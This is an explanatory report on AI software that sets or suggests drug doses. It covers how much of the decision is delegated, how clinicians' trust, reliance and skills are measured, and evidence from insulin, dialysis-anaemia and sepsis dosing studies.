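# AI that sets drug doses: effects on clinicians' trust, skill and oversight

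## How a drug dose is set and what it means to hand the decision to software

Drug-dosing software calculates how much of a medicine a patient should receive. The simplest systems suggest a dose to a clinician, who decides whether to use it. Others write the prescription or control the pump that delivers the drug, without anyone approving each dose. Software now sets or suggests doses of insulin, anaemia drugs, sedatives and heart-failure medicines, and in the US state of Utah it renews routine prescriptions.

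Handing the decision to software also changes clinicians' work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians moving from decision-maker to "AI reviewer", accepting, rejecting or revising an answer instead of working one out themselves. This arrangement assumes that people review machine output well and consistently, and AHRQ warns that they do not always do so.

### What goes into a dose

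A prescriber usually starts from a standard amount and adjusts it to the patient, often beginning with body weight. A child of 20 kg who needs 5 mg per kilogram gets 100 mg, but if somebody enters the weight in pounds, as 44, the calculated dose is 220 mg. Kidney function matters because many drugs leave the body in urine. When the kidneys filter slowly, ordinary doses of these drugs build up from one day to the next, so clinicians estimate the filtering rate from a blood test for creatinine, a waste product. Other drugs can also affect the dose a patient needs. Some antibiotics strengthen the effect of warfarin, a blood thinner, so a dose that had suited the patient for months becomes too high.

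For many drugs, these facts give only a starting point. The clinician then measures the response (such as blood pressure, clotting or blood glucose) and changes the dose in steps, a process called titration. Insulin needs more titration than most drugs. *A mobile health monitoring-and-treatment system*, a paper on software for diabetes care, lists reasons to change an insulin dose, including the carbohydrate in each meal, glucose before the meal, expected exercise, changes in weight, newly started drugs, surgery and infection.

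How much an error matters depends on the drug's therapeutic window, the range of doses high enough to work but low enough to avoid serious side effects. Most drugs have a wide window, according to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in *Setting and Implementing Standards for Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs*. The FDA defines the few exceptions, called narrow therapeutic index drugs, as those for which a small difference in dose or blood concentration may make the treatment fail or cause life-threatening or lasting harm. The paper *Narrow Therapeutic Index drugs* quotes a numerical test from US regulations, a less than two-fold gap between the median effective dose and the median lethal dose. Nicola Davies's examples in The Pharma Letter include warfarin, lithium (for bipolar disorder), levothyroxine (a thyroid hormone), and tacrolimus and cyclosporine, which prevent rejection of a transplanted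 organ. Patients on such drugs often need regular blood tests to keep the level in range, according to GoodRx, a US drug-information company.

In a hospital, three people are normally involved in choosing and checking a dose. The prescriber, usually a doctor, chooses the drug and the amount. A pharmacist compares the order with the patient's weight, kidney tests and other medicines. The nurse who gives the drug confirms the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and also sees the patient's condition at that moment, which the other two may not. Outside hospital, the pharmacist often has no laboratory results, there is no nurse, and the patient makes the final check. Much of the value of these checks comes from each person knowing something the previous one did not, because repeating the same calculation with the same figures adds very little.

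### A correct sum and a wrong dose

Insulin shows the problem in a few lines of arithmetic. When a patient's blood glucose is too high, a correction dose brings it down:

correction dose = (measured glucose − target glucose) ÷ correction factor − active insulin

The correction factor is how far one unit of insulin lowers the patient's glucose. Clinicians often estimate it by dividing 1,800 by the units of insulin the patient uses in a day, so someone who uses 45 units a day has a factor of 40 mg/dL. Active insulin, or "insulin on board", is insulin from earlier doses that is still working. The calculation subtracts it from the new dose so that doses don't stack.

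Suppose a patient's glucose is 250 mg/dL, the target is 110, one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, and 1.5 units are still active. Lowering glucose by the required 140 mg/dL takes 140 ÷ 40 = 3.5 units. Subtracting the 1.5 units still active leaves a correction dose of 2.0 units.

Now suppose that the sensor is wrong and true glucose is 200. The gap is then 90, which calls for 2.25 units, and after the subtraction the right dose was 0.75. The patient instead receives 2.0 units on top of the 1.5 already active. Together they lower glucose by 3.5 × 40 = 140, from 200 to about 60. The usual low limit is 70. (Researchers often report "time in range", the share of time a patient's glucose stays between set limits, usually 70 and 180 mg/dL.)

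A reviewer who checks the calculation will get 2.0 units again and approve the dose. Catching the error requires information the formula doesn't use, such as a finger-prick result, seeing that the patient is sweating and confused, or knowing that nothing had happened to make glucose rise that fast.

The usual safeguards do not help much here. *AIDCare* gives a similar formula for a prototype diabetes system, with a floor of zero and a maximum dose, but 2.0 units is an ordinary amount and would pass any reasonable cap. A more sophisticated calculator can do worse. *Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* (Pinsker, Church and colleagues, 2022) describes one that also uses the trend from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM), a sensor worn on the body, and raises the suggested dose by up to 30% when glucose is rising. If the sensor's error is growing, the false readings look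 like rising glucose. At the full 30% increase, the dose becomes 2.6 units, and by the same arithmetic the patient's glucose would end at 36 mg/dL.

The figure for active insulin is itself an estimate. The pump in *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* treats insulin as declining in a straight line, so if the duration is set to four hours, a 10-unit dose given two hours ago leaves 5 units. The 1.5 units above could then be what remains of a 3-unit dose. *AIDCare* uses an exponential curve, so two programs with the same dosing history may subtract different amounts.

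### Four degrees of delegation

Engineers have long graded automation by how much of a task the machine takes over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and stresses that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Four degrees of automation are enough to describe drug dosing, and the 2.0 units of insulin can illustrate each.

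With advice, or advisory dosing, the software proposes a dose, which a clinician must see and accept before it takes effect. Giving anything other than the proposed dose is an override. If nobody acts on the proposal, the dose is late or missed. The nurse who reads "2.0 units" still has to decide to give it, and can ask for a finger-prick test first.

In a veto design, the software's prescription stands unless a clinician changes or declines it, so if nobody acts, the dose goes ahead instead of being held back. The clinician can still see each dose before the patient gets it, but a record of unchanged doses doesn't show which ones a doctor examined and which ones a doctor never opened. How well a doctor can check each dose depends largely on how long they have and how many other prescriptions are waiting.

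Under autonomy with escalation, the software sets doses within agreed limits and passes the remaining cases to a clinician. The clinician sees those cases before treatment and the rest afterwards, in an audit or when something goes wrong. The arrangement is safe only if the software identifies the cases that need a clinician. A glucose reading of 250 is common in diabetes, so a faulty reading of 250 would not trigger an escalation unless the software had a second measurement to compare it with.

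The last degree is the closed loop, in which a device repeatedly measures the patient, computes a dose and delivers it. FDA describes the parts as sensors, control algorithms and actuators (here, the pump). People choose the settings, answer alarms and review the results, but doses come too often for anyone to approve each one. Feedback corrects some errors. If a dose is too small, for example, the next reading is still high and the device gives more. But feedback cannot correct a sensor that always reads 50 too high. A loop that aims for 110 with such a sensor will push true glucose towards 60 while its screen shows 110.

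Strictly, autonomous dosing means that software sets or changes a dose and the dose takes effect without a human approving that decision. The American Medical Association (AMA), which maintains the codes US doctors use to report their services, uses "autonomous" more loosely. Its *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026, classifies medical software for those codes and divides the "autonomous" class into three levels. At Level I, the software only gives advice, and a clinician must implement or reject it. Level II requires a "reasonable opportunity to negate the impending action", which is close to a veto design, though the text sets no minimum time. At Level III, the software starts the action and continues unless a clinician intervenes, and the doctor typically oversees a run of interventions rather than each one. Level III includes both autonomy with escalation and closed loops. A product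 labelled "autonomous" may therefore never change a dose by itself. The distinction matters in practice because AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech* reports 43 codes accepted under the scheme, some of them for insulin dosing.

Device regulation makes a similar distinction. FDA's *Product Classification* has one entry for software that calculates suggested insulin doses from continuous glucose monitor readings and another for controllers that calculate doses and command a connected pump to deliver them.

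### Four kinds of software

How much of the decision is delegated to software is separate from how the software calculates the dose. The correction formula is a fixed, written rule. The same inputs always give the same dose, and a pharmacist can work through it by hand.

A control algorithm also follows written mathematics, but it runs repeatedly on new measurements. The controller in the Omnipod 5 insulin pump predicts future glucose levels and increases, decreases or suspends insulin accordingly, according to an FDA clearance reproduced by Innolitics. Checking one of its doses requires knowing how much insulin the pump had already delivered and what glucose levels it had predicted.

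Developers build a data-driven dosing model by fitting a program to past records or simulated patients, rather than writing the dosing rule themselves. The program learns how a patient's measurements relate to a dose or an outcome. It may capture patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it may also reproduce the habits and gaps of the hospitals that supplied the records.

Language-model agents are the newest kind of dosing software. A large language model is a program trained to produce text, and an agent connects one to tools so that it can read a patient's notes, ask about side effects, look up a laboratory result and submit a prescription. Unlike a formula, an agent can use a sentence such as "I've been skipping the evening tablet", but it can also misread it.

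Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, separates systems that a clinician can inspect directly, such as transparent rules and established clinical scores, from opaque ones that produce an explanation alongside the answer. Clinicians can read a transparent rule as part of checking it. A generated explanation may not reflect how the system computed the answer, so the clinician has to check the explanation too, and fluent wording is no evidence that a dose is right.

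Any of the four kinds of software can be used at almost any degree of delegation. A fixed rule can control a pump all night, and a language-model agent can be limited to drafting suggestions. The Omnipod 5 combines two degrees of delegation. Its automatic controller adjusts the background insulin, while the calculator that Pinsker and colleagues describe suggests mealtime and correction doses that the user can change before delivery.

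### Trust, reliance and skill

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. A nurse can distrust a dose calculator but follow it because the ward's protocol requires her to, or trust it but ignore it on a busy night. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, concludes that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

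The acceptance rate is the share of recommendations that clinicians carry out unchanged. Much of its appeal is that hospitals can compute it from records they already keep. But a clinician who accepts a recommendation of 2.0 units may have meant to give that dose anyway. The switch fraction, another measure in the review, measures how often people change their first answer after seeing the advice. It can be measured only if they commit to an answer beforehand.

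Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so unlike the two figures above, it depends on the correct dose. Raees and Papangelis describe two ratios for measuring it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the right answer when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

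A hypothetical example shows why both measures are necessary. Software recommends the right dose for 90 of 100 insulin orders and the wrong dose for 10. Before seeing the recommendations, a nurse chooses the right dose for 70 of the 90 and 8 of the 10, or 78 in total. She then accepts every recommendation, so her acceptance rate is 100% and her total rises to 90. Her relative AI reliance is 20 out of 20, because she switched to the right dose in all 20 cases where she had been wrong and the software was right. Her relative self-reliance is 0 out of 8, because she abandoned her own correct dose all 8 times the software disagreed with it.

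Doses are harder to score this way because 1.9 units is hardly a mistake when the correct dose is 2.0, so researchers have to set a tolerance in advance. They can instead measure the "weight of advice", which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the software's. A nurse who would have given 1.0 unit, but gives 1.5 after the software recommends 2.0, has moved halfway.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow wrong automated advice, or to miss a problem because the software did not flag it. Greengrass gives the usual names for these errors, commission and omission. A nurse makes an error of commission by giving the recommended 2.0 units despite suspecting low glucose, and an error of omission by never looking at the patient because no alarm sounded. Several experiments have measured both by planting wrong advice or withholding an alert, then comparing the errors with those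 of clinicians who work unaided. According to AHRQ, time pressure and heavy workload make the bias worse. AHRQ also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

Patient outcomes are a separate measure. Trials often test whether software is non-inferior to clinicians, meaning its results are worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. Software can pass that test even as the clinicians who supervise it lose the ability to spot its bad doses.

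Deskilling is the loss of an ability a clinician once had, through lack of practice. Measuring it requires testing the same people with the software switched off, before and after a long period of use. Some papers, including *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, use a definition that requires only that clinicians have fewer opportunities to exercise a skill. A hospital could measure this by counting the doses its staff still work out themselves, but the count might fall for years before anyone's ability did. Aviation has a long-standing concern that less practice leads to loss of ability. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns in its design standard that operators cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that they may lose knowledge or skill in the long term if they are less actively involved.

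Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because software did the task during training. *AI In Dental Education* places it in a clinician's formative years. Greengrass argues that it can happen at any age, since a senior doctor is a beginner when facing an unfamiliar problem. On this view, a consultant who has only ever prescribed a new drug with software may never have learned to dose it. A single test can't distinguish that consultant from a colleague who learned to dose the drug and then forgot. Greengrass predicts that the colleague would relearn faster, so retraining both and comparing how long they take could help tell them apart.

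Clinicians also need to learn how to judge the software. *Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) reports a proposal from Nan Liu's team at Duke-NUS Medical School in Singapore that never-skilling can happen in three ways: students never develop the reasoning, never learn when to verify an output, or lose the habit of monitoring their own thinking. Greengrass adds mis-skilling, in which a clinician learns the software's mistakes as good practice. A test of dosing skill that asked only for the correction sum would miss most of this. To test these skills as well, it would have to give the clinician a reading of 250, a finger-prick result of 200 somewhere in the notes, and a recommendation of 2.0 units.

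## Insulin and anaemia dosing advice: how often clinicians follow it

Acceptance rates for dosing advice are often very high. At three hospitals in Shanghai, doctors adopted 752 of 760 insulin recommendations (98.9%). They may have checked each dose and agreed with it, or they may have more or less stopped checking. Either could produce this rate.

### Insulin advice in Shanghai

That figure comes from a randomised trial reported in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The trial tested iNCDSS (insulin clinical decision support system) in 149 adults hospitalised with poorly controlled type 2 diabetes. Endocrinologists first chose each patient's insulin schedule. The researchers then assigned 75 patients to the software and 74 to three senior endocrinologists, each with more than ten years' experience.

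iNCDSS is a machine-learning model built from hospital records. It reads the patient's information, including the current insulin schedule and finger-prick glucose results, and calculates the insulin doses for the next 24 hours. A doctor reviewed and confirmed those doses on the morning round. Patients in both groups wore a glucose sensor, but the doctors didn't use its readings to choose doses, so it served as a separate measure of the results.

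Over five days, time in range was 76.4% with the software and 73.6% under the senior doctors. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the software's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 8.0 points better. The lower end of that interval is within the 6-point margin for non-inferiority, so the software was non-inferior to the doctors. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the software did better. No patient in either group had a glucose level below 40 mg/dL.

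The trial compared doctors' dosing with software doses that a doctor confirmed. Because the confirming doctors changed so few doses, the trial comes close to a test of the software alone, though in fairly straightforward patients. It excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease and people who had surgery during their stay. A reviewing doctor is more likely to know something the software doesn't about such patients, so the rate on a general ward may be lower than 98.9%. The three comparison doctors also co-wrote the paper and knew that their own dosing was the benchmark.

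There is little other evidence of this quality. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, searched for randomised trials of AI in insulin management and found seven, which were too different to pool. The reviewers took the 98.9% as a sign of high acceptance among doctors.

### How a learning system arrives at a dose

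Several of the Shanghai researchers had earlier published the mathematics of another insulin system, RL-DITR, in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023). RL-DITR uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Trying out insulin doses on real patients would be dangerous, so the program is trained on a simulated one.

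The simulation, called the patient model, is based on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. It divides the day into seven periods around meals and bedtime, and predicts glucose in the next period from a patient's history and a proposed dose. The predictions are rough: they were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL) for test patients from the hospitals that supplied the records.

A second model, the policy model, proposes the doses, from 1 to 40 units. The patient model predicts what each dose would do, and the program gives the predicted result a reward between −1 and 1. Any reading below 70 mg/dL gets −1, the worst score. The policy model then proposes the next dose, and so on until the two have worked through a whole day. The program values the day's plan as follows:

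value of plan = r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.9²r₂ + … + 0.9⁶r₆ + 0.9⁷V

Each r is the reward for one period, and V is the program's estimate of how well the patient will do after that day. The factor of 0.9 makes later periods count for less, so the last reward of the day has about half the weight of the first (0.9⁶ = 0.53). At each step the program keeps the ten best plans so far, and at the end it recommends the one with the highest value.

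Training also penalises the policy model for departing from the doses that doctors gave in the original records. The penalty helps the model avoid extreme doses that happen to look good in a flawed simulation, and it also brings the model's doses closer to what the doctors judging them would give. On the test records, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.10 units. A doctor who would have given 11 units makes only a small change by accepting 12, so the acceptance rate for a system like this partly measures how well it has learned to copy doctors.

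Wang and colleagues tested the RL-DITR software in stages. They first gave the software and 15 doctors the cases of 40 past patients, and compared their doses with those of three expert endocrinologists. The software's doses differed from the experts' by 1.18 units on average. The average difference was 1.46 units for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors.

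Three endocrinologists judged 40 of the AI's insulin regimens at the bedside, for 20 patients. At first review, they found about 70% acceptable but adopted a smaller share. A doctor can find a regimen acceptable and still prefer another. When they repeated the review at least two weeks later, they adopted 77.5%. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as growing trust. That may be right, but the test was small, and familiarity with the new screen could also explain it.

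Finally, 16 patients had up to five days of treatment guided by the software, and doctors adopted 90.2% of its recommendations. Average glucose fell from about 200 mg/dL in the first 24 hours to 155 mg/dL in the last 24. However, there was no comparison group, and the patients would probably have improved without the software because they were in hospital to get their glucose under control, ate standard meals and had a doctor review their insulin every day.

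### Following advice without trusting it

Space GlucoseControl, an older intensive care system, offers a better test of what acceptance rates mean because its users held very different opinions of it. *Glucose control in intensive care* (Amrein, Kachel and colleagues, 2014) reports a study of the system in 40 critically ill patients, half in Graz, Austria, and half in Zürich, Switzerland.

The device links an insulin pump to the pumps that deliver a patient's liquid food. A nurse measures blood glucose and enters the result. A control algorithm uses this result, the patient's weight, and the insulin and carbohydrate already given to estimate how resistant the patient is to insulin. It then proposes an insulin rate and a time for the next measurement, between 30 minutes and four hours away. The pump changes its rate only after the nurse confirms, so the device is not a closed-loop system.

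Nurses overruled 59 of the device's 3,285 recommendations (1.8%), with no significant difference between the hospitals. In 54 of the 59 cases they gave less insulin than the device proposed. The changes ranged from tiny, such as 0 units an hour instead of 0.6, to large, such as 5 instead of 15. Sometimes nurses overruled the device only because they felt uneasy about the rate.

After the study, the researchers surveyed the nurses about efficacy and reliability. On efficacy, 93.9% of the answers from Graz were favourable, compared with 11.1% from Zürich. On reliability, 63.6% of respondents in Graz chose "complete trust", compared with 11.1% in Zürich. Glucose control was nevertheless better in Zürich, where patients spent 93.1% of the time in the target range (about 80 to 150 mg/dL), compared with 83.4% in Graz.

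If acceptance measured trust, such a wide difference in opinion between Zürich and Graz should have affected how often nurses overrode the device. It apparently didn't, which suggests that nurses will follow a device they don't much like. But the difference in opinion is less certain than the percentages make it look. Only 18 of 64 nurses in Zürich returned the questionnaire, and 2 of them rated efficacy favourably. The figure for all 64 could therefore be anywhere from 3%, if none of the 46 nonrespondents viewed the device favourably, to 75%, if all of them did. In Graz, which had 46 nurses, 31 of 33 answers were favourable (the paper also gives the number of replies as 31), and the same calculation gives a range of 67% to 96%. The two ranges overlap only if almost all the nonrespondents in Zürich viewed the device favourably.

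The staffing in Zürich weakens the comparison further. A dedicated study nurse ran the device there during the day, and the ward's own nurses, who had brief training, ran it at other times. The study nurse may therefore have made many of the decisions to accept recommendations, while the opinions came from the nursing staff as a whole. Amrein and colleagues blame the poor ratings on training and equipment. Nurses in Graz had practised one-to-one on virtual patients and already used the same make of pump, while those in Zürich had to learn to use the pumps as well as the device.

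One patient's case illustrates the point about trust more clearly than the questionnaire does. The patient's glucose was stable at 117 mg/dL, and the device advised keeping insulin at 6.4 units an hour and measuring again in four hours. The nurse felt uneasy and measured after 90 minutes. Glucose had dropped to 81, but the nurse did not enter the new reading, and the insulin continued at the same rate. At four hours, glucose was 38, the only severe low in the study. Amrein and colleagues think the algorithm would almost certainly have stopped the insulin if it had received the 81. A count of overrides would class this nurse as having followed the advice and would miss the doubt that led to the extra measurement.

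Satisfaction scores from Shanghai also seem to bear little relation to how often doctors followed the advice. Doctors adopted 98.9% of recommendations in the iNCDSS trial and 90.2% in the RL-DITR trial, so they rejected advice about nine times as often in the second. Yet overall satisfaction was almost the same, at 4.1 and 4.14 out of 5, and both systems scored 4.0 for effectiveness. Only 10 doctors in the iNCDSS trial and 14 in the RL-DITR trial completed the forms, and the patients differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

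The acceptance rate is an even poorer measure of whether clinicians can judge the advice. Suppose 15 of the 760 iNCDSS recommendations had been unsafe. The doctors rejected 8 recommendations in total, so they would have accepted at least 7 unsafe ones, and the acceptance rate would still be 98.9%. If all 760 had been good, the same rate would be close to ideal. Researchers can distinguish these situations by planting unsafe doses in experiments.

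### When doctors say no

Doctors follow advice less often when it conflicts with what they normally do. In *Individualized Therapy Optimization for Type 2 Diabetes*, Lozhkina, Piazza and colleagues (2026) showed 12 general practitioners and 12 endocrinology specialists the records of 18 patients for whom an AI model had departed from treatment guidelines. The model, from the Swiss company Metadvice and the University of Bern, recommends combinations of diabetes drugs rather than exact doses, but several of its recommendations amounted to stopping insulin.

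The doctors often found the suggestions medically reasonable but didn't routinely follow them. For one group of patients, the model recommended replacing a GLP-1 drug (a class that lowers glucose and often weight) with an SGLT2 inhibitor, which makes the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine. General practitioners objected to the cost and possible side effects, and most preferred to keep the GLP-1 drug and stop insulin cautiously. For a second group, the model recommended replacing insulin with an SGLT2 inhibitor. Doctors thought this useful but wanted to taper the insulin, and some wondered whether the patients' doses were too high to stop.

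They most resisted stopping insulin in the third group, whose HbA1c averaged 8.3%. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects glucose over roughly the past three months. The general practitioners would consider stopping insulin in this group only in palliative care, and the specialists also thought these patients' glucose was too high to stop it.

Many of these objections concern factors that the model could not take into account. Its definition of a successful treatment was a fall in HbA1c of at least 0.3 points (for patients at 6.5% or above) without weight gain in heavier patients. That definition left out the drug's price and whether the patient would stop insulin immediately or over two months. A doctor who refuses a recommendation for those reasons may still agree entirely with the model's prediction.

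The evidence for the model's recommendations was also weak. Among past patients whose treatment happened to match them, 22 of 34 (65%) met the target, compared with 20 of 37 (54%) whose treatment followed the guidelines. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.48). The refusals therefore can't be counted as mistakes, and accepting more recommendations would not necessarily have helped patients.

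The study found no statistically significant difference between specialists and general practitioners in their willingness to accept the advice, but with 24 doctors it could have missed a fairly large one. It also showed the guideline recommendation next to the model's and asked doctors to compare them, which invites disagreement in a way that seeing a single dose on a morning round does not.

### Anaemia dosing on dialysis

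People on dialysis often become anaemic, and clinics treat them with iron and drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, such as darbepoetin. Clinics aim to keep haemoglobin, the protein in red cells that carries oxygen, within a narrow range. Researchers have linked high doses of these drugs with strokes and blood clots. Dosing is difficult because red cells live for months, so doctors must choose the next dose long before they see the full effect of the last one.

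Fresenius Medical Care, which runs dialysis clinics in many countries, developed the Anemia Control Model to help with anaemia dosing. *Performance of a Predictive Model for Long-Term Hemoglobin Response to Darbepoetin* (Barbieri, Bolzoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a model meant to predict the response three months ahead. The full system, described in *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* (Garbelli, Baro Salvador and colleagues, 2024), uses a neural network to simulate how a patient's haemoglobin would change under different doses of darbepoetin and iron. It scores each simulated outcome against clinical targets and suggests the dose with the best score. The inputs include about four months of haemoglobin results, measures of iron and inflammation, and recent treatment. The system makes a suggestion each month, which a kidney doctor accepts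 or rejects.

Barbieri's team first reported the anaemia software's effect on patients in *An international observational study suggests that artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (2016). The study followed 752 patients at three clinics in different countries through 12 months of standard care and then 12 months with the software. The share of haemoglobin results on target rose from 70.6% to 76.6%. The median darbepoetin dose fell about 27%, from 0.63 to 0.46 micrograms per kilogram a month, and each patient's haemoglobin fluctuated less. When doctors followed the software's suggestions, 83.2% of results were on target.

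A before-and-after comparison like this can't separate the software's effect from the effects of other changes between the two years. Haemoglobin improved while drug use fell, which is encouraging because a clinic could not have achieved both just by giving everyone more of the drug. But new staff, a new iron policy or pressure from management might have contributed. For example, since 2014 Fresenius has run a quality programme across its European clinics that trains doctors and sets monthly haemoglobin targets.

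Later work also came largely from the manufacturer. A conference abstract by Garbelli, Bellocchio and colleagues, in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Guide Medication Dosage*, again associated the software with better anaemia management and lower drug use. A UK trial, ANEMEX, stopped early. According to its registry entry, Vifor Fresenius Medical Care Renal Pharma's *Artificial Intelligence for Optimal Anemia Management in End-stage Renal Disease* (2017), usual practice at the site had "caused unforeseen issues" for the software. Even if completed, the trial would have compared a past period with a later one, according to the design summary on Syfrah, which reproduces the entry.

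### Why accepted advice looks better than it is

The 83.2% may not show what the software could achieve if doctors followed its suggestions, because doctors chose which ones to accept, and their reasons may have affected haemoglobin directly.

In a hypothetical example, software suggests doses for 100 stable patients and 100 unstable patients, who have an infection or some bleeding. The suggestions have no effect, so 85% of stable patients and 65% of unstable patients reach the target whichever dose they get. Doctors are comfortable accepting advice for stable patients and accept 80 of those suggestions, but they accept only 20 for unstable patients. Of the 100 patients whose doctors accepted the suggestion, 81% reach the target (68 stable and 13 unstable). Of the 100 whose doctors rejected it, 69% do (17 stable and 52 unstable). Accepted advice therefore appears 12 percentage points better,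 even though it made no difference.

This is an example of confounding, in which something other than the advice, here the patient's condition, affects both whether doctors accept the advice and the result. Confounding can also make the advice look worse than it is, if doctors mostly follow the software in difficult cases where they have no firm view of their own. The 83.2% alone is not enough to tell how much of the advantage comes from the advice.

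Garbelli and colleagues tried to correct for the fact that a doctor's decision may depend on the patient. They studied patients whose doctors had accepted more than 65% of the software's suggestions. For each patient they estimated a propensity score, the probability that a doctor would accept that many suggestions given the patient's age, illnesses, test results and other characteristics. They then paired about 1,950 of these patients with patients who had similar scores at clinics without the software. Over the following year, the software group had 74.3 hospital admissions per 100 patient-years and the comparison group had 86.7. Survival did not differ significantly between the groups.

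Matching can balance only the differences that researchers measure and include, and a large difference remained between these groups. About 75% of the software group received haemodiafiltration, a more intensive form of dialysis, compared with 19.5% of the comparison group. Clinics that used the software also tended to offer this treatment, and the researchers could not separate their effects statistically.

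The entry rules may also have biased the comparison. Patients in the software group needed at least three suggestions from the software, while those in the comparison group needed only three haemoglobin tests. The software makes no suggestion for patients who have recently missed a lot of dialysis, so people who often skip it were more likely to be in the comparison group. These patients may well go into hospital more often whatever software their clinic uses.

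Comparisons in anaemia treatment have been misleading before. *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, a report on a pilot trial of another personalised dosing method, notes that randomised trials of higher haemoglobin targets gave different results from observational studies of patients with similar haemoglobin levels. Outcomes in patients with high haemoglobin did not show what treating patients to reach that level would do. Similarly, patients whose doctors accepted dosing advice cannot stand in for all patients whose doctors received it. Both the pilot and the iNCDSS trial assigned patients at random, and the iNCDSS trial also counted every patient in their assigned group, including any whose doctor had rejected the software's dose.

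## Sepsis treatment advice: do clinicians notice an unsafe dose?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides antibiotics, intensive care doctors give intravenous fluid, which increases blood volume, and vasopressors such as noradrenaline, which raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little of either can deprive organs of blood, and too much fluid can also damage them. Nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient, and doctors who see the same case often prescribe quite different amounts.

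Bad advice is harder to recognise in sepsis treatment than in insulin dosing. A wrong insulin dose shows up in the patient's glucose within hours, but a patient with sepsis may die days after a long series of decisions, and it is rarely clear which of them mattered. Researchers at Imperial College London have tested whether doctors notice unsafe advice by showing them deliberately unsafe dose recommendations and counting how many they stopped.

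### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Much of this research grew out of the AI Clinician, a dosing model that Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. Like the insulin system RL-DITR, it uses reinforcement learning. It was trained on data from 17,083 patients in Boston intensive care units, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023).

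The developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering program sorted the blocks into 750 groups, called states, based on similarities in patients' vital signs, blood tests and other measurements. The model treats all patients in a state alike, regardless of what happened to them earlier. Its 25 treatment options each combine one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels.

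The reward depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days, on a scale from −100 for death to 100 for survival. To link a dose given now to an outcome that far away, the program uses the records to work out where patients in each state tended to go next. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the value of a dose is:

value of dose a in state s = sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

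P is the probability that a patient in state s who receives dose a will be in state s′ four hours later, and V is the value of that later state. Suppose a low vasopressor dose leads to a state with a value of 70 in 60% of cases and to one with a value of 20 in the other 40%. The dose then has a value of 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 50. If giving no vasopressor has a value of 40, the program selects the low dose. It repeats these comparisons across all the states, updating the values as its choices change, until the choices stop changing. The resulting list of one dose per state is called the policy.

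This policy puts more patients on a low dose of vasopressor than the doctors in the records did, and it gives less fluid (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2019).

### Judging a policy on patients it never treated

The developers estimated how well the policy would work from the records of patients whom doctors had already treated. Their method, importance sampling, relies on patients whose treatment happened to match the policy. Each patient gets a weight, calculated from one ratio per four-hour decision:

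weight = (p₁ ÷ d₁) × (p₂ ÷ d₂) × … × (pₙ ÷ dₙ)

Here p is the probability that the policy would choose the dose the patient received, and d is the probability that doctors would choose it for someone in that state. If the policy chooses only one dose for each state, p is 1 when the doctor gave that dose and 0 otherwise. A single mismatch therefore makes the patient's weight zero and removes the patient from the estimate.

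Very few patients may have received the policy's dose at every decision. If doctors chose that dose half the time, independently at each decision, only one patient in 8,192 would match the policy over 13 decisions. A database of 19,275 patients would contain about two such patients, and the estimate would depend on whether those two lived. The weighted version used for the AI Clinician makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias, and it cannot make up for having so few matching patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) also warns that the effective sample is much smaller than the database.

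The figures of 13 decisions and 19,275 patients come from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including Komorowski. They trained a standard reinforcement-learning program on sepsis records and found that it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the program recommended minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly ever tried, over treatments with known bad results.

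Gottesman's team then tested whether the evaluation methods could distinguish a good policy from a bad one. They compared the learned policy with the doctors' own treatment, random doses and no treatment, and the estimates overlapped widely. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors under one method but not under another. The recommendations were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the clustering from a different random start, using 100 states, the new policy matched the old one only about 26% of the time.

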